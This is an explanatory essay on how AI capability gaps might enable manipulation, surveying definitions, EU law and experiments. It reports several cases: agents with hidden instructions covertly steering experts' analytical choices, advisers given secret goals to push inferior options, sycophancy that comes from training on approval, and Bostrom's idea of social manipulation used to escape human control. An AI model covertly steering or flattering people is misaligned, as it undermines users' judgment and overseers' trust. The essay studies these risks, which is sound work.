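# How large capability gaps between AI and humans could enable manipulation and erode safeguards

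## The argument from capability gap to lost safeguards

In AI safety and governance, a capability gap is the difference in skill at a given task between an AI system and the person or institution it deals with. Many such gaps are old and harmless, such as a pocket calculator's advantage over an accountant at long division. The worry is that an AI system far better than people at working out what they believe and want might also be able to steer them. Markets and democracies protect people only to the extent that they can judge their own interests. If the system did steer them, shops would stay open and elections would go ahead, but what people bought and how they voted would depend more and more on the system, or on whoever ran it.

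Influence, in the broadest sense, is any change one party causes in another's beliefs, desires or actions. A doctor who explains a test result influences the patient, and this is unobjectionable. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgment. Philosophers dispute its exact boundaries, but this rough definition is enough to state the argument.

### Three kinds of gap

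People who say AI is "ahead of humans" usually don't specify which humans, or how many. The simplest case is one AI system against one person, such as a chatbot and a voter typing to each other. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that in such conversations AI systems moved people's political attitudes further than elite competitive debaters did, though the lead disappeared once the AI had to write at human speed and length.

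Institutions are harder to manipulate than individuals. A bank or a ministry has many staff, records, lawyers and its own software, and it can take time over a decision, so a system that could persuade any single employee might still fail to sway the institution. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a higher bar still for AI "superpowers" in *Superintelligence* (2014). As *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the book's sixth chapter, explains, Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. No result about chatbots and individual voters comes close to showing a skill at that level.

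A capability gap can also exist between two AI agents, systems that act for someone over many steps, when each party uses its own. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the AI company's employees let agents buy and sell personal belongings for them. Some agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model, and others on its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus agents got $2.68 more on average when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. Participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. This was a small pilot with volunteers from one office, but it shows how a difference between agents can disadvantage one of two otherwise equal people without that person noticing.

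### Measuring a gap

Chess has the cleanest measure. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist, devised a rating system in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will do against each other. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) gives the standard formula, which for a player rated *a* against an opponent rated *b* comes to:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

E is the expected score, with a draw counting as half a win. Equal ratings give 0.5, a 100-point lead gives 0.64, and a 200-point lead gives 0.76. If the player is 400 points ahead, the exponent is −1, so E is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so an 800-point lead gives 0.99.

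Elo ratings need a winner, and most interactions between people and AI systems, such as a conversation about pensions, don't have one. Researchers who study persuasion therefore tend to measure how much people's agreement with a statement shifts on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a control group. Elo ratings are also valid only within the pool of players that produced them. If ten AI models play only one another, their ratings rank those ten but can't be used to predict how any of them would do against a person.

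Skill in one domain is also poor evidence of skill in another. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, describes how people watch a machine do something that only a very clever human could do, conclude that the machine is clever, and expect it to do as well elsewhere, because a clever human would. They might expect a machine that proves hard theorems to be a master negotiator too, for example.

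The evidence for this is weak. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) had ten language models play 22 social games and compared their Elo ratings with their scores on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning. In hidden-role games such as Werewolf, where players must work out who is secretly on the other side, models that scored higher on the tests tended to win (rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.76). In economic games of bargaining, trading and paying into a common pot, test scores had almost no correlation with Elo ratings (−0.05 and 0.05). GPT-5-mini, one of the two best models overall, accepted 81% of the bargaining offers that gave it less than half. The study covered only ten models, most of them small, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

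In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar split within emotional skill. OpenAI's GPT-5 ranked second of nine models on test questions about recognising emotions and judging social situations. In open-ended emotional conversation, it ranked last in Chinese and second to last in English, often because it responded to distress with a list of solutions.

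In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models on a single capability scale using their results on 38 benchmarks. They acknowledge that no single number can capture what a model can do, but theirs predicted scores fairly well, so a model that beats another at mathematics is probably better at many other tasks too. However, the argument is about the gap between AI and people, and a scale that ranks models against each other does not show how any model compares with people on each task.

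AI capability in late 2026 is high but uneven. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) places social cognition among the strongest abilities of current systems and action planning among the weakest. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) rates their persuasive skill between professional and peak human level in laboratory conversations, but only between median and professional level in the real world.

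### What markets and democracies rely on

Market safeguards are the freedom to accept or refuse a deal, competition, reputation, disclosure rules, and contract and consumer law. Democratic safeguards are elections, open debate, a free press, and officials and courts that check one another. Both rest on the assumption that people can tell reasonably well what serves their interests. Buyers turn down a bad offer only if they see that it is bad. A cheat's reputation suffers only if past customers know they were cheated. Disclosure rules give people facts but leave them to weigh those facts themselves. Voters can remove a government that has harmed them if they notice the harm and blame the right people for it. Even courts mostly wait for someone to bring a complaint.

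Shoppers and voters only have to judge well enough, not excellently. The safeguards can work despite many errors, as long as the errors are scattered and people get a chance to correct them. A party that could push many people's errors in one direction, and keep them from noticing, would remove both conditions.

Markets and democracies have long dealt with professional persuaders. Burtell and Woodside (2023) point out in *Artificial Influence* that the idea of a democratic election depends on persuasion, and that advertisers spent more than $700 billion in 2021, about 0.75% of world output. But they also observe that people had thousands of years to learn one another's failings and to develop law, social norms and markets to handle them. People have had no such practice with AI systems.

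### Where the worry comes from

Bostrom's 2014 list of six superpowers included social manipulation, alongside intelligence amplification, strategising, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI system might use social manipulation to escape human control, win support, or get people to act as its plans required. Bostrom also argued that a system with uneven skills could build the social skills it lacked if it was good enough at AI research.

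In 2020 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo extended the worry to persuasion tools, meaning software that analyses audiences, selects their news, chats with them or coaches a human speaker through a conversation. He argued that such tools need no general intelligence, and that their makers can refine them on millions of conversations, far more than any human persuader will ever have. He expected the tools to improve gradually and defences to improve too. But he thought that even a modest decline in a society's collective judgment would matter, because it would make the society worse at noticing and solving its other problems, including the dangers of AI.

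In 2021, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes tried to quantify this worry in *Risks from AI persuasion*, which defines "highly competent persuasion" by a test. People talk to an AI for as long as they like, after being warned that it may lie to them and can fake videos and images. The AI passes if, about half the time, people come away trusting it above their other sources of information and still do so over the next few days. Barnes gave a 15% chance that this would become technically possible, with about $100 million of effort, at least a year before AI systems capable of long-range strategic planning. Barnes gave a 30% chance for a milder version, a companion bot with as much sway over someone's opinions as a charismatic and opinionated partner. Barnes called these numbers "very made-up" and judged the threat perhaps ten times smaller than the standard scenarios in which AI systems pursue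 the wrong goals.

The idea reached a much larger audience in October 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it overtook people in general intelligence (reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*). In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover.

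### The argument in five premises

These writers disagree about how bad things could get and how soon. The reasoning they share comes to something like this:

1. A large capability gap arises between AI systems and the people or institutions they deal with. This is false if progress stalls near the human level, or if people and institutions keep pace by using AI themselves.
2. The gap extends to understanding people. Social skill might lag far behind mathematics and coding, or people might simply be too unpredictable for anyone to read much better than a close friend does.
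3. Understanding people gives a system the power to steer them. Against this, a person might be easy to read and still hard to move.
4. Some system, or its owner, has reason to use that power. The premise fails if developers can reliably build systems that inform people without steering them, and if owners stand to lose more than they gain by doing otherwise.
5. Existing safeguards do not stop it. Competition, law, rival persuaders or a capable AI adviser on the person's own side might be enough.

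If all five hold, people go on choosing and voting, and their choices no longer protect them.

The argument needs all five premises. Someone who gave each one an 80% probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all five together about 33%. But each premise can be true to a degree, and if all five were partly true, some protection would still be lost, which is roughly what Kokotajlo expected.

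Some of the sharpest criticism concerns the step from understanding to power. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who reviewed Bostrom's book, objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a superintelligent machine and a human to a human and a mouse. Davis suggested that an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison, since an elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but no particular control over mice. Barnes adds that our ancestors had a great deal to lose from manipulation, so evolution should have made it rare for easy tricks to let a stranger change what someone does in important matters.

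This argument is good for strangers and short encounters but much weaker for long relationships. Friends and partners probably change people's views far more than advertisements do. Barnes notes that the main thing human persuaders lack is personal time with each target, and an AI companion or assistant would have plenty of it.

The premise about motive does not require bad intent. Barnes warns that developers who train a system on customers' approval will tend to get one that tells people what they want to hear and so entrenches their existing mistakes, even if nobody set out to build a persuader. This is close to the accident that Altman came to worry about. Deliberate use is also easy enough to imagine, since advertisers, governments and ideological movements already pay for persuasion.

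In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) imagine a "super-persuader", a system that could talk almost any person or group into almost any position or deal, unless they had a similarly powerful AI to help them. They argue that in a world with such systems, consent could no longer be the main thing that makes a transaction acceptable, and adults would need protections like those the law now gives children. They suggest that consent should count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser, or if an "AI guardian" approved the deal. This replaces the gap between an AI system and a person with a gap between two AI systems, and a guardian much weaker than the persuader may offer little protection. In Anthropic's office market, the average price was $18.63 when Opus agents represented both buyer and seller, and $24.18 when an Opus agent represented the seller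 and a Haiku agent represented the buyer.

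## What counts as manipulation, and what is only persuasion or deference

To be useful, an AI guardian would have to distinguish manipulation from other kinds of influence. If it blocked every attempt to change someone's mind, it would stop good doctors along with swindlers. Courts and regulators have to make the same distinction. Philosophers, computer scientists and the European Union have proposed tests that mostly agree about crude cases but disagree about subtler ones, such as an honest adviser with a leaning that the client doesn't know about.

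### Manipulation and its neighbours

Suppose a financial adviser wants a customer to move her pension to another fund. If he shows her that the new fund charges lower fees and gives her the documents to check, he is using rational persuasion, which means influencing someone with reasons and evidence that they can examine and reject. If he falsely tells her that her old fund is about to close, he is deceiving her. If he threatens to hold up her payments until she signs, he is coercing her by leaving her no acceptable alternative, even though she can see what he is doing.

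He could also ring her when the stock market has just crashed and she is frightened, and talk only about losses. Everything he says is true and she is free to refuse, yet most people would call this manipulation. Or she might tell him that he has been right for ten years and that she'll sign whatever he recommends. This is deference, which means adopting another person's judgment because one trusts it, without weighing the reasons oneself.

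Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, arrange most of these terms in a tree. They define persuasion as influence that works through a person's thinking and that the person can in principle resist, which excludes coercion. Persuasion divides into rational persuasion and manipulation, and deception is manipulation through false beliefs. Other writers use "persuasion" only for the rational kind. Jones and Bergen prefer the broad sense because people and AI systems told to change someone's mind tend to mix rational persuasion with manipulation.

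Deference has no branch of its own and is awkward to place. The customer who defers changes her mind because of the adviser's record, without looking at the reasons for his advice.

### Three philosophical definitions

In an influential 2019 definition, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, writing about online manipulation, describe manipulation as hidden influence that deliberately exploits weak points in how someone makes decisions. Secrecy separates manipulation from both persuasion and coercion. Someone who changes her mind through rational persuasion understands why she did so, while someone who finds out that she was manipulated feels "played". Secrecy also makes manipulation wrong, because people can neither consent to nor resist an influence they don't know about.

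Some manipulation is open. A man may know that his mother is making him feel guilty and visit her anyway. The philosopher Robert Noggle therefore lists pressure as one of three common accounts of manipulation, along with trickery and bypassing reason. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, accept that more covert influence is, on average, more manipulative, but they advise against tying the two closely together because covertness is sometimes a misleading sign of manipulation.

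The definition of manipulation as influence that bypasses reason can be too broad or too narrow. Zachary Kenton and colleagues based a definition for language models partly on this idea, and acknowledged that their definition might also cover a story that plays on its reader's emotions. The idea can also miss cases of manipulation, because carefully chosen true facts can mislead someone who reasons about them without error.

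A third account emphasizes exploiting weakness, so it needs a definition of weakness. When a country makes organ donation the default, registrations rise sharply, because few people bother to change a default. The policy exploits inertia and saves lives. Some call this beneficial manipulation, while others think it still wrongs people by bypassing their judgment. If limited time and knowledge also count as weaknesses, almost any expert who advises a layperson could be accused of exploiting one.

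### Four marks for AI systems

All three accounts grew out of cases with a human manipulator, but an AI system might learn to manipulate people without any designer wanting it to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises the reward it receives in training. Carroll and colleagues make this precise with causal influence diagrams, which show a system's decisions, the relevant features of the world and the reward, with arrows from causes to effects. The system has an incentive to control some feature if a path leads from its decision through that feature to the reward. Take a social media feed that shows a user some posts (*a*) at time *t*. The posts affect the user's later tastes (*s*), and those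 tastes affect later clicks, which are the reward (*r*):

a(t) → s(t+1) → r(t+1)

If developers train a content feed to maximise total clicks over time, it has an incentive to change the user's tastes into ones that are easier to satisfy. Training it only on the next click removes this incentive. The incentive also depends on how much the system can influence people. A feed that could barely affect anyone's tastes would gain few clicks that way, so a growing capability gap can create incentives to influence people where none existed before.

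In this framework, a system intends an effect if its behaviour makes sense as the product of reasoning or planning towards some objective, whether or not it is conscious. One formal version, by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, counts an action as intended roughly if the system performed it, could have done something else, and had no option that scored better by its own goals and picture of the world. This definition is hard to apply to a language model because researchers cannot simply look up its goals or its picture of the world.

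Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking them is an unreliable way to measure it, because they may misunderstand the system and because a question such as "did it change your mind?" encourages them to say yes.

On one definition, an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. This is difficult to apply to changes in belief, because people's views change all the time, often for the better, and it is hard to say what someone who has used a news feed for five years would believe if she had never opened it.

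Carroll and colleagues don't combine the four into a single definition, and they point out exceptions. A system can have an incentive to manipulate but never act on it, for example because it had too little training.

### The legal test in Article 5

The European Union's AI Act had to settle on something that a regulator could apply. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that meet all of these conditions:

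1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A companion clause, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, violations have carried fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

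The word "purposefully" in the AI Act's ban is hard to reconcile with "the aim or the effect", because an effect can be unintended. Under the Act's preamble, a company can breach the ban without intending harm, but it is still unclear whose purpose makes a technique manipulative. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) sets out several options: the purpose of the designer, the product or the user, or the effects that a reasonable person would have foreseen, as in negligence law. Foreseeability seems the most workable of these for systems that learn their behaviour in training, because it doesn't require proof of what anyone intended.

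The requirement of significant harm makes the ban much narrower than any of the philosophical definitions. A chatbot that slightly shifted a million people's choices might do no significant harm to any one of them. The preamble does recognise harm that builds up over time, which could matter for products that waste a little of someone's time every day for years.

### Three hard cases

Suppose three of a drug's ten trials went well, and an AI system tells a patient only about those three. Everything it says is true. If the patient doesn't know that the system has picked out the good results, this is hidden influence. But her reason is fully engaged, so on the bypassing account nothing is wrong. Jones and Bergen give the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line. The answer seems to depend on whether the listener knows that the speaker is selecting. Jurors hear one-sided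 cases, but they know which side each lawyer is on, and they hear the other side too.

Selection is also a task at which a more capable speaker has a real advantage. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, states it as a mathematical problem. A speaker has a set of true facts *F* and wants a listener to believe a claim *E* with probability at least *p*. Is there some subset *R* of the facts for which

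π(E | R) ≥ p,

where π is the listener's probability once she has heard *R*? Wojtowicz proves that this problem is NP-complete. It is easy to check that a given selection works, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, because each added fact can change what all the others suggest. This helps to explain why people who could look up every fact themselves still end up adopting someone else's story about them. The proof concerns the worst case, and many real cases are easy, as Wojtowicz notes. The model also assumes a listener who takes the facts at face value and never wonders why she is hearing these ones.

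Now suppose that the system withholds nothing. In ten minutes it makes forty true and relevant claims, each of which would take two minutes to check. AI systems do persuade people partly by making many claims. The listener would need eighty minutes to verify them all, so she takes most of them on trust or walks away. The system hasn't hidden anything from her or played on her emotions, but this isn't quite rational persuasion, because she can examine the reasons only in principle. An expert who already knew thirty-five of the claims could have checked the other five in ten minutes. Whether a message counts as rational persuasion therefore depends partly on who is listening, and a large enough capability gap could leave people able only to accept or reject an honest argument as a whole.

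Flattery is a hard case for a different reason. Suppose a model trained on users' ratings tells people what they want to hear, as Barnes warned, and praises every business plan it sees. In the terms of Carroll and colleagues, the model clearly has an incentive to flatter, because its replies can raise its ratings by pleasing users. Its intent is much less clear, since training may simply have given it a habit of praise. The user can see the praise but not where it comes from. One compliment does very little harm, but a year of them might cost someone her savings. A definition that requires intent would not count this as manipulation, though one based on effects probably would.

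### Honest advice from an adviser with a leaning

The hardest case is an adviser that argues honestly and hides no facts when asked, but has a leaning its client doesn't know about. There is now a randomised experiment on such a case.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) starts from the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by recruiting 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Each analysed data for a fictional farming cooperative whose board wanted to know whether an advisory service for farmers raised productivity by 3 to 4%, which would justify expanding it.

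The analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had to make four analytical decisions to reach a recommendation. Each decision had two defensible options. For each analyst and decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without falsifying anything, and to back down if the data clearly went against it.

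The analysts went with the agent's side on 86% of the analytical decisions, where chance would give 50%. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options, and 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), an excitable account in the Chinese technology press, breaks the figure down:

| Decision | The two options | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
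| Weight of each farm | All farms equal, or larger producers count for more | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time, or levels with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or the full membership | 81% |

The researchers' main measure was the share of analysts who chose option A when the agent favoured A, minus the share who chose A when it favoured B. In the trial, this difference was 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). A difference of that size would result if analysts followed the agent 86% of the time whichever option it favoured, because 86% of the first group and 14% of the second would then choose A.

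When an analyst had already taken a side before the agent spoke, the analyst switched 60% of the time if the agent disagreed and 6% of the time if it agreed, though this rests on only 38 cases. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that the agent stated its view before the analyst did on 77% of decisions. On 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

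The agent had a much smaller direct effect on the final recommendation. About 54% of analysts recommended expanding the service when the agent favoured expansion, against 36% when it favoured closure. The registered estimate of the effect was 17 percentage points (p = 0.069), which means that if the agent's leaning made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7 times in 100. The result is not significant at the usual 5% level, but with 50 people a real effect of that size could easily fail to reach significance.

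The drop has a fairly simple explanation. Each of the four earlier choices could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3 to 4%, so analysts had little left to decide once they had an estimate. In an exploratory analysis of those who recommended either expanding or closing the service, the coin flips on the earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. An adviser that settles the intermediate steps may therefore need to argue very little about the conclusion.

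When justifying their choices afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, adds that six analysts guessed that the study was about AI influence, but none suspected a coin toss.

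These last figures are weaker evidence of unconscious influence than the headlines suggest. A scientist who accepts a colleague's argument will usually give that argument when asked for her reasons, and may not mention the colleague. This would be ordinary rational persuasion. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were convinced or just went along. But the answers do show that a reader of the final reports could not have told how much the agent had decided.

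Another 11 analysts chose to work without AI. Six of them made serious errors, compared with 3 of the 50 who used the agent, and the group's median time was 90 minutes instead of 65. The analysts had picked their own group, so differences in skill might explain part of this, and 11 people is a small sample. Still, the result suggests that the agent's users gained accuracy and speed in return for the influence they accepted.

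The trial has other limits. It used a single task with synthetic data, and the agent argued for one side because the researchers had told it to. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after 17 participants had started. They also didn't compare the agent with a human colleague, so the trial can't show that an AI agent sways analysts more than a confident person would.

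Whether the agent manipulated anyone depends on the definition. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective that is hidden from them, and the agent seems to have done that. The answer is less certain under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition. The agent kept its leaning secret but argued openly, and the only weakness it exploited was the analysts' failure to ask for the other side. If manipulation has to bypass reason, the analysts who thought the arguments through were not manipulated. Article 5 almost certainly doesn't apply, because both options were defensible and nobody suffered significant harm.

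AI models still have leanings in ordinary use, when nobody has assigned them preferences. According to KIberblick, an agent without assigned preferences chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Perhaps nobody at Anthropic ever decided whether farms should count equally or by output. If so, the model's influence would not count as manipulation under a definition that requires intent, even if thousands of analysts adopted its habits.

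Advisers with worse aims can also be hard to spot. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a study in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues gave AI advisers the hidden goal of promoting an inferior option. Some participants were choosing products, while others wanted advice on emotional problems such as a fight with a close friend, where the inferior options included avoidance and self-blame. In the emotional cases, the advisers shifted preferences towards the inferior option by up to 20 percentage points. This is manipulation on nearly any definition, yet at least three quarters of participants in these cases called the advisers helpful.

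### Why people defer to a better judge

Deferring to a better judge is often rational, even for someone who has thought about the question and disagrees, so it would be a mistake to treat the analysts as dupes.

Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time and her adviser does so 90% of the time, with independent errors. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. Only the adviser is right in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of cases, and only she is right in 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%. So they disagree in 34% of cases, and the adviser is right in about 79% of those. She should therefore defer whenever they disagree, except on questions she can tell she is unusually good at.

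A record of success quickly strengthens the case for deferring to an adviser. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the adviser is right 95% of the time or only 70%. Each correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of the 95% figure by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. After twenty correct answers in a row, those odds are roughly 450 to 1.

The record can't distinguish an honest adviser from one that is honest except when something important to it is at stake. Both would give the same twenty correct answers, so those answers don't change her odds between the two. The record also covers only questions whose answers she could eventually check, such as whether a bridge stands up. She will probably still extend her trust to questions she can't check that way, such as whether a study should weight farms equally.

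Expertise helps to some extent. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals took the same data-science hiring test with the same AI agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more got through more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often accepted slower progress so they could break the task down and scrutinise the agent's output.

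In Anthropic's trial, by contrast, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence (IT之家, *AI悄悄“带偏”专家*, 2026). Both samples were small, but the results are compatible, because experts are good at catching mistakes and the options the agent favoured in Anthropic's trial were not mistakes.

Extreme deference seems to be rare so far. Anthropic looked at 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI's role was large enough to fundamentally compromise the user's judgment. It found this potential in 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject. Most involved people who repeatedly sought guidance on personal and emotional decisions, and users tended to view such exchanges favourably. A measure this strict would not count the analysts in the trial, who kept their judgment but mostly didn't use it to challenge the agent.

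### The argument from earned trust

An AI could gain influence without any special talent for manipulation. People and organisations that follow a very good adviser will tend to do better than those that insist on checking everything, so competition rewards deference. As the adviser keeps being right, its clients ask it harder questions, including some whose answers they can't judge. They also let it summarise their documents, rank their messages and look up objections to its own proposals. Its leanings then determine many of their decisions, wherever those leanings came from.

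This version drops the second of the original argument's five premises, that the gap extends to understanding people, and replaces the third. A system could be very bad at reading faces and moods and still gain enormous influence by being excellent at tax law, so doubts about whether AI can ever be a superhuman persuader don't weaken this version. For highly capable systems, this looks like the more probable route, because users would build up the influence themselves, for good reasons, and would have little cause to resist it.

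One objection is that human experts, such as engineers and economists, have for centuries advised people who can't follow their work. Societies have coped with these experts' considerable influence, even though the experts have their own interests and blind spots.

Human advisers, however, are numerous and often disagree. Clients have also usually been able to follow at least the outline of their advisers' reasoning. If thousands of organisations consult the same model, its leanings push all of their decisions in the same direction. Wright quotes the trial paper's warning that agreement between experts might then reflect the model's assumptions rather than independent judgment. Markets and democracies can tolerate error partly because people make different mistakes, and this would remove that protection.

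Asking a second AI system would often help a client, especially if that system came from a different company and had instructions to find fault. It would help less if the two systems had similar training and so similar leanings. If they disagreed about something the client didn't understand, she would have to decide which to trust, most likely based on their track records.

The more fundamental objection is that deferring to a better judge is mostly good. The analysts who used the agent made far fewer serious errors than those who worked alone, and clients lose little by following an adviser whose leanings are harmless. This seems right, and it means that the argument from earned trust shows that the adviser has influence, but not that the influence is harmful. For it to be harmful, the adviser's leanings have to differ from its clients' interests in ways the clients would not notice. That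 might happen because a developer or advertiser wanted it, or because training went slightly wrong.

There may also be a limit to what people will accept on trust. The agent in the trial moved people between two reasonable options, and the result doesn't suggest that it could have talked them into an absurd one. A client can still reject a bizarre recommendation. But a system that suggested only reasonable options could have a large effect over many decisions, as the four small choices about farm data changed the final recommendation.

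The trial's researchers suggest that agents should present the strongest case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Either would replace some deference with rational persuasion. But both take time, which people hoped to save by using an agent. An agent that writes the case for each option also still chooses what goes into it.

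## How well an AI could model a person

The original five-premise argument, unlike the argument from earned trust, depends on how well an AI system could model a person. A model of a person is whatever the system holds that lets it predict what that person believes, wants or will do. It might be a written profile or patterns in a neural network's weights.

### Populations, individuals and conversations

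People who worry about AI that "knows us better than we know ourselves" often conflate three tasks: predicting how a population will respond to something, predicting how one person will respond, and planning a conversation that changes that person's mind.

Suppose 60% of voters support a new tax. A system that has only this figure can describe the population accurately, but its best guess about any one voter is that they support the tax, which is wrong for 40% of voters. A better system might predict how every voter would answer today. That still wouldn't be enough to predict which opponents could be persuaded, or what would persuade them, because that requires predicting how a message they haven't yet received would change their views. In a real conversation, the system would also have to gather the information it needed as it went, mostly by asking questions.

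AI systems can already simulate a population's survey answers fairly well without knowing anything about any individual. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that simulates groups of survey respondents, is small enough to run on a laptop, and was developed without interviews or records of individuals. It got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, counting a prediction of no difference as half right. About 6% of the simulated respondents would have had to change their answers for the simulated results to match the real ones. The system had trained on surveys from the same families as those in the test, which made the test easier, but its error on new questions was similar, at about 5%.

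### Simulating particular people

Individuals are harder to model. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer ask 1,052 American adults about their life stories and views on society, for about two hours each. The participants then took a personality test and the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and played some economic games for real money. A language model answered the same questions in each person's place. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 Anthropic model.

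Predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone would match 59.3% of the survey responses. Simulations given only demographic facts such as age, race and politics did barely better, at 60.4%. The interview raised this to 69.4%, and adding the person's answers to other survey questions raised it to 72.8%. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

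An earlier version of the study became known for the figure of 85%, which is the simulations' accuracy divided by people's consistency with themselves. This figure can make the simulations seem closer to copies of people than they are, because on the current data, always picking the most common answer scores about 75% on the same measure. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between the accuracy of the most common answer and people's own consistency the simulations close. Simulations based on the interview close half of it, and those based on both the interview and the survey close two thirds.

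Sometimes the interview transcript contained the answer under another topic. More often the model had to infer it, for example by working out that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each two-hour transcript, accuracy was still 67.1%, so roughly 25 minutes of talk gave about three quarters of the full interview's advantage over demographics.

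The interview and survey, in which people described their lives and values at length, did not help the simulations predict choices in economic games, such as how people would share money with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with the interview and survey. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The simulated players were also more likely than real ones to choose whatever earned the most.

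The largest test of such simulations, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), had less encouraging results. The researchers created a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a language model the person's earlier answers to over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and preferences. The same people then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, ranging from views on hiring algorithms to willingness to share a news story. To measure accuracy, the researchers divided the average gap between the twin's and the person's answers by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

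| What the answers drew on | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| The model, with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| The model and 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| The model and over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Twins given the 500 answers were not statistically detectably more accurate than twins given 14 census-type facts. Twins also varied less than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. A correlation of 0.20 means that the twins accounted for about 4% (0.20 squared) of the variation between people.

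The correlation did improve with more data, which matters for steering. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic simulations might give 3 for both, while full twins might give 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but the full twins put the two people in the right order, which is all an advertiser needs to decide which of them to approach.

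Park's simulations did much better than Peng's twins, and the difference in tasks is a likelier reason than newer models. Park and colleagues predicted attitudes from other attitudes and from conversation about related matters, while Peng and colleagues deliberately used unfamiliar tasks. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and got no improvement over the older GPT-4.1. Their twins tended to fall back on generic answers and were closer to the model's defaults than to the people they represented. Simulations don't always do this. Park's best ones matched the real person more often (73% of the time) than they matched a generic simulation (64%).

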